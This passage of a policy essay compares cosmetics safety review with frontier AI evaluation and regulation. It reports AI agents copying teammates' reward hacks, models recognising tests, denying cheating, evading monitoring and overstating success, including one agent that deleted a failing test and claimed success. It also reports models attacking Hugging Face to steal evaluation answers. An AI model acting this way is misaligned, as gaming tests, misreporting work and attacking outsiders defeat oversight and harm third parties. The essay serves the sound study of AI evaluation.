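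The two parts of the GLM-5.2 hacking test show a similar effect. The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten jobs that involved building working exploits. It would have scored well on a safeguards test that consisted only of questions.

The number of attempts matters as well. Gray Swan reports the chance that one attempt at getting help with chemical weapons succeeds, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt has probability $p$ of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

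$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would become a 19% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and 5.7% would become 59%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some safeguards block every version of a request. Still, a reader who sees only the figure for one attempt may badly underestimate what a patient attacker can do.

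Most tests also examine one agent at a time, while companies increasingly deploy agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it.

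Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a fresh problem with an empty record: 70% did so, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record before. So a low score from a test of single agents may not hold once the same model works in a group.

Counting combinations of a model and a setup would make more sense than counting models. Suppose customers use a model in a chat app, as a single coding agent and in a team of agents, but testers have tried only the chat app. Coverage is 100% if we count models and 33% if we count combinations. Weighting the combinations by use would raise the 33% if most people use the chat app, but a failure might do the most harm in the untested team of agents.

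Testers cannot try every combination, but they can report which ones they tried. The GLM-5.2 assessment does this well. It states that the testers ran the model on their own servers with no added safeguards, and that results might differ on Z.ai's own service. When a system card gives a single cheating rate without the instructions used in the test, readers can't tell whether the rate applies to them.

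### When a model recognises a test

Some models can tell that they are in a test and act on it, as Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists such awareness among three reasons why testing a finished model just before release is not enough. (Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's employees, and it is trying to become such an evaluator itself.)

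The possible error is easy to calculate for an extreme case. Let $m$ be the cheating rate that a tester measures and $q$ the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. If the model never cheats in those runs, and users' tasks never look like tests to it, its cheating rate in comparable real tasks is

$$r = \frac{m}{1 - q}$$

A model that cheated in 0.8% of test runs and recognised nine tests in ten would cheat in 8% of comparable real tasks, as often as a model that cheated in 8.0% of test runs and never recognised a test. A ranking of models could therefore partly reflect how good each one is at spotting tests.

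Recognising a test probably doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. The British institute's tasks, with their hidden strings, look a lot like exercises, yet every model still tried to cheat. A model might even follow the rules less closely when it recognises a test, because nothing real appears to be at stake. Nobody can correct a score for this effect without knowing its direction and size.

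Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to them, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. They also often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

This limits every coverage figure for AI, whatever its denominator. A model counts as tested whether or not it behaved during the test as it would have with a customer. The share of models whose everyday behaviour anyone has reliably measured is therefore lower than the share of models tested, by an unknown amount.

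Records of real use avoid part of the problem, because the model is doing real work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. Agents seriously evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions and seriously overstated their success in about 2%. In one case, an agent deleted a test that it could not get to work, then said it had converted the set of tests.

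These rates are lower than many of the test results, but tests include temptations that an ordinary session may not. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, which ran the study, so they may not be typical. For most closed models, only the developer has enough records of real use to repeat the study.

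## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Cosmetics and frontier AI have similar institutions, but they review very different things. The comparison therefore works well for what each party must do before a sale, but poorly for how long a review stays valid, whom a failure hurts and how many reviews are enough.

### Selling first

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. US law gives no one that power over most cosmetics or over AI models, and it does not prescribe particular tests for either.

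One objection to the comparison is that the government restricted two AI releases in summer 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called these interventions improvised regulation and reported that officials privately admitted a hands-off approach was untenable. The few developers the White House watches may therefore face something closer to an approval requirement than cosmetics companies do.

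Makers are responsible for safety in both industries, but the duty is clearer in cosmetics, where the law bans products that may injure people in ordinary use. AI developers are less sure of their legal liability. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

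The Panel's verdicts have no legal force, and the newest AI commitments are similar. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes independent audits. Duball reported that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

Cosmetics companies almost entirely avoided ingredients that the Panel had called unsafe, but many kept using ones for which it had insufficient data. If AI developers behave similarly, they will act when an auditor finds a clear danger but carry on when the auditor can't tell whether a system is safe. Audits may often be inconclusive because the methods are so new.

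### What companies report and what analysts count

The Panel set its priorities using voluntary filings, so it could easily miss ingredients that companies had not reported. AI testers have a similar problem. Companies decide whether to give them access, and do so under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Anyone can test a released model without the developer's permission, just as EWG could read the labels on shampoo bottles, but outsiders can't do this with models that a company uses only internally.

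The dispute over denominators also applies to AI. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, describes how it might have arisen under SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train and cost over $100 million. Computing gets cheaper every year, and one projection had the cost of such a training run falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model could therefore have dropped out of the law's scope without becoming any less dangerous. An early version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure.

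Coverage of the models under such a law could rise towards 100% without any new testing, because the denominator would shrink. Part of CIR's rise from 11% to nearly half also came from a change of denominator.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes defining frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks rather than by cost. This tracks ability better, but whoever picks the benchmarks also decides which models are counted when coverage is calculated.

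### A fixed substance and a changing system

Glycerin stays the same substance, but an AI model may behave differently a month later because developers and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. It also makes evidence hard to combine. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but a regulator who receives a report about one AI system has to work out which other systems it applies to.

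This objection is strong, but cosmetics are less stable than it implies. Plant extracts vary with the season, and people use ingredients in mixtures that the Panel has never assessed. A saved copy of an AI model is more stable than marigold extract, since its parameters are numbers and a computer can check that two copies match. The objection applies mainly to a brand name such as Claude, which covers many versions and setups. A tester can avoid part of the problem by stating exactly which version and tools the result applies to.

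That doesn't help for long if customers soon move to another version. The Panel normally reconsiders an ingredient after 15 years, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. If testers complete $r$ reviews a year and each stays useful for $L$ years, the number of useful reviews at any time settles at

$$S = rL$$

At the Panel's early pace of about 44 ingredients a year, $S$ would reach 660 after 15 years. For an AI tester working at the same pace on models that stay in use for a year, $S$ would never exceed about 44. CIR reached high coverage by accumulating verdicts over decades, which AI testers cannot do because models are replaced too quickly.

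The speed of review also matters, because a review that appears six months after launch is useful for only half the life of a model that lasts a year. Hassabis proposes that developers share models for review up to 30 days before release. A 30-day wait would be roughly 7% to 10% of a 10-to-15-month life.

### How few reviews would be enough

Unlike cosmetics, frontier AI might need only a few reviews a year for full coverage. Axios reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want rules for a small class of very powerful models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, completed more than 40 evaluations in about two years, or roughly 20 a year. If there were 20 frontier models at any time and each lasted a year, that pace could cover all of them once. In cosmetics, 20 reviews a year that each stayed valid for 15 years would cover 300 ingredients, or 5% of the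 6,000 that companies had reported using in 2017.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend on an industry having few firms, because the regulator can then keep track of them all. But they list reasons why AI might not remain such an industry. Better algorithms make training cheaper, and small organisations can make important changes to an existing model.

By July 2026, more developers already seemed to be nearing the frontier. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, much sooner than many people had expected. Some observers suspected that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of American models. If other developers can catch up that way, there will be more models to test, and some will come from countries where American testers have little influence. A US rule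 on sales could apply to a foreign company that wants American customers, but Kahn notes that it would not apply to a model that another government built for its own military.

A small number of developers also doesn't guarantee a small number of systems, because each developer may have many experimental versions that it never sells.

### Who gets hurt and whether anyone can undo it

Shoppers can avoid an unreviewed cream they distrust, but an AI model can harm outsiders who never chose to use it. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the answers to their own evaluation. OpenAI was still testing those models at the time.

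Cosmetics can hurt bystanders too, such as salon workers who breathe in formaldehyde from the hair straighteners they apply to clients. But this harm stays near the product, whereas an AI agent can attack a company anywhere. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a related distinction between the organisations that buy an AI system and the people they use it on, who often have much less power. Use-weighted coverage measures how much of the buyers' activity involves reviewed models, and may be a poor measure of the risk to everyone else.

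A check at the point of sale may also come too late for AI. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will steal and use it, while a thief could run a stolen AI model. They ask whether some activities, such as a large training run, should need approval even if the developer never releases the result. Cosmetics regulation has no obvious equivalent, since an untested lotion in a laboratory poses little risk to anyone.

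Cosmetics and AI models also differ in how completely they can be recalled. The FDA can now order a company to recall a cream, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends that hosting platforms remove harmful models and tell regulators about those they can't take down. Closed models, however, can be recalled more completely than cosmetics. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer, while no cosmetics company could retrieve every jar it had sold.

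So the problem is specific to open weights, which the federal framework for early testing reportedly excludes.

### Known harms and unknown ones

Toxicologists mostly know what they are looking for. Drug regulators, for example, have studied liver damage for decades and can measure it and estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of anything similar for catastrophic AI risks is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation. People can describe some AI harms but can't assign them a probability, and nobody has yet imagined others.

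They compare the second problem with financial institutions' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Attempts to provoke an AI model into misbehaving have the same weakness, because testers mostly try what somebody has already thought of.

Carpenter and Ezell compared AI with drugs, but AI differs less from cosmetics. The Panel and the European committee disagreed over how to calculate a safe level of the preservative MI, and the FDA could not reach a conclusion on 19 of the 25 PFAS it reviewed. Knowing which harms to look for helps little when nobody has done the studies. Some AI tests also have clear outcomes, such as whether an agent followed an attacker's hidden instruction. But AI lacks a reliable way to estimate the chance of a disaster from a test score.

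### A market of 100 models

A made-up market shows how these differences affect a coverage figure. Suppose there are 100 AI models and outsiders have evaluated 15, which account for 80% of all use. Coverage is 15% by count and 80% by use.

Now suppose that evaluated models fail in 2% of uses and unevaluated models in 50%. Both rates are invented, but the gap between the best and worst agents in Gray Swan's cheating test was wider. Of every 1,000 uses, 800 involve evaluated models and produce 16 failures, while the other 200 produce 100. The unevaluated models therefore cause 100 of the 116 failures, or about 86%, with a fifth of the use.

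More generally, if evaluated models carry a share $w$ of use and the others fail $k$ times as often, the unevaluated models' share of failures is

$$F = \frac{(1-w)k}{w + (1-w)k}$$

In this example $k$ is 25. Even when $k$ is only 4, the unevaluated models cause half of all failures if evaluations cover 80% of use. When $k$ is 1, they cause 20% of failures, which equals their share of use, so the 80% figure is not misleading.

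A test prevents failures only if someone acts on the result, so the 86% is not the share of failures that more testing would prevent. If developers fixed the other 85 models until they also failed in 2% of uses, failures would fall from 116 to 20 per 1,000 uses. If developers fixed nothing, but bad published scores led half of those models' users to switch to the models already evaluated, failures would fall to 68.

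Coverage can also be weighted by risk, so that each model counts in proportion to its use $u_i$ multiplied by the expected harm per use $h_i$:

$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} u_i h_i}{\sum_i u_i h_i}$$

Here $R$ is the set of evaluated models. If all failures are equally harmful, risk-weighted coverage in the example is 16 out of 116, or 14%.

That figure may understate what the evaluators covered. Perhaps all 100 models would have failed in 50% of uses, and the 15 improved because developers fixed problems that evaluators found. In that case the evaluators covered 80% of the original risk, and the formula gives 14% only because their work succeeded. A better formula would use the harm that each model would cause without a review, but nobody knows this for an untested model. CIR relies on rough judgements made in advance, such as always putting a hair dye on its priority list.

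The picture changes again with a rare catastrophe that only the five most capable models could cause, each with equal probability.

| Measure | Share covered by the 15 evaluated models |
|---|---|
| Number of models | 15% |
| Use | 80% |
| Ordinary failures | 14% |
| Risk of catastrophe, if all five are among the 15 | 100% |
| Risk of catastrophe, if one of the five is not | 80% |

The missing fifth model could be one that its developer uses only internally, which no measure of public use would include.

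Whether the five matter more than the other 95 depends on the size of the risk. Suppose people use the models a billion times a year and ordinary failures, at $1 each, cost a total of $116 million. A $1 trillion catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $1 billion, almost nine times as much. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $10 million, and ordinary failures matter more.

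No one can measure that probability. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrific imagined outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule. Evaluating all five models also wouldn't eliminate the risk. If a test had a 60% chance of finding the danger, and developers acted on half of those findings, 70% of the risk would remain.

### Whether approval would fit AI

In October 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had also said that the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs, although the White House later softened this position.

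The phrase "an FDA for AI" is ambiguous, because the FDA approves drugs but oversees most cosmetics without approving them. The main arguments in the debate concern drugs and medical devices, so applying the cosmetics record to them requires inference.

Carpenter and Ezell see strengths in approval. Companies test more because the regulator probably demands more evidence than they would demand of themselves. A company with more products on the way also wants the regulator's good opinion. But approval requires a well-defined product, tests that a regulator can observe, known risks and a way to detect cheating, and frontier AI does poorly on all four.

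Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. Under the 1906 drug law, the US government could act only after a drug was on sale. Premarket review began in the 1930s, and from 1962 companies had to prove that their drugs worked. On this view, regulators could learn from lighter AI rules what they need to know for stronger ones.

The history of cosmetics makes that path look less certain. Congress covered drugs and cosmetics in the same 1938 act, but it didn't require companies to list their cosmetics with the FDA until 2022, and even then it didn't require approval. The earlier voluntary programme had also taught the FDA little, because companies had filed only about 3% of their products. If regulators are meant to learn from light regulation, reporting probably has to become compulsory early. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulation doesn't reliably move in one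 direction, and that the worst AI harms could occur before regulators have learned enough.

### Lessons from the drug side of the FDA

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It argues that a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its permission, and much less afterwards. A study that Carpenter and Ezell cite supports this. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

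Cosmetics fit the argument well, as the FDA's long delay over formaldehyde in hair straighteners showed.

The institute's second lesson is that approval produces knowledge, because drug companies had to research how their products worked in order to sell them. Cosmetics can serve as a rough control group here. The same agency regulates them without demanding evidence before sale, and the data on many ingredients are still missing. (It is only a rough comparison, since drug profits can pay for trials that a face powder's could not.)

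The institute thinks FDA-style approval suits particular applications of AI better than the general models underneath them, whose possible harms are too varied to list in advance. Similarly, in cosmetics, a verdict on an ingredient doesn't settle whether a finished product is safe. But approving applications would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models were not part of any product. For general models, the institute suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

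It also credits doctors and insurers, who can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that regulators have approved. Retailers such as Sephora have begun to provide a limited version of this check for cosmetics by sharing chemical hazard assessments. Cloud providers and large corporate customers could provide a similar check for AI.

### Compulsory audits before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, goes further than AI Now. It interviewed 20 experts and concluded that general-purpose models may pose risks as great as those of the medical devices the FDA classes as highest-risk. It wants developers to prove their models safe before release, with compulsory outside audits and a regulator that can examine the evidence itself. It accepts that the cost of complying could favour large companies and suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users.

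Industry leaders have moved toward supporting mandatory evaluations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it opens, according to Axios. Hassabis prefers a standards body funded mostly by industry and modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States.

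CIR closely matches the first stage of that plan. It is funded by industry, uses outside experts, relies on voluntary cooperation and has no veto. It has stayed at that stage for fifty years. One case doesn't prove that an AI body would stay there too, but it supports AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's view, reported by Kahn, that voluntary testing needs a precise plan for becoming compulsory.

 Bengio also called for independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards.

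Funding is the other worry. Kahn cites a consultancy's finding that, in its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that AI companies should pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining what "safe" means.

The Panel's record suggests checking who appoints a review body's members as well as who funds it, since an industry-led committee chooses the Panel's members. The Panel's open meetings and published evidence partly make up for this. An AI body could not be as open, because some of its findings would be national security secrets, so it would need other, stronger guarantees of independence.

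None of these plans has become federal law. The administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it went no further. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control.

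### The case against an FDA for AI

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that approval kills people by delaying useful products. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are too cautious because people blame them when an approved drug does harm, but rarely for deaths that a delayed drug would have prevented. Delaying a general-purpose AI model could hold up progress in many fields at once.

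The essay adds that large companies can afford the paperwork and startups can't, and that requiring approval for systems that produce speech may violate the First Amendment. It supports voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to specific threats.

The essay's argument about delay is serious, but it misleadingly compares the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes with the 10 to 15 months that a model lasts. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of research and trials as well as the FDA's review. A 30-day review of an AI model would be a much smaller burden, if it stayed at 30 days.

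The cosmetics record partly supports the case against compulsory approval. By 2017 the Panel had found only 12 of 4,740 ingredients unsafe, so compulsory approval would have held up about 395 ingredients for each one it rejected. If regulators had also stopped the 117 with insufficient data, the ratio would have been about 37 to 1. Approval makes more sense when dangerous products are common or when a single one can do enormous damage. People disagree about whether frontier AI could do that much damage.

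The cosmetics record gives less support to the essay's alternative, voluntary testing and reporting. The cosmetics industry had both for decades, and they worked worst where information was missing. Compulsory listing and injury reports have since given the FDA a much fuller picture of the market, without making companies wait for approval. Similar duties for AI developers would avoid most of the delay the essay warns about, although they would not stop a dangerous model from going on sale.
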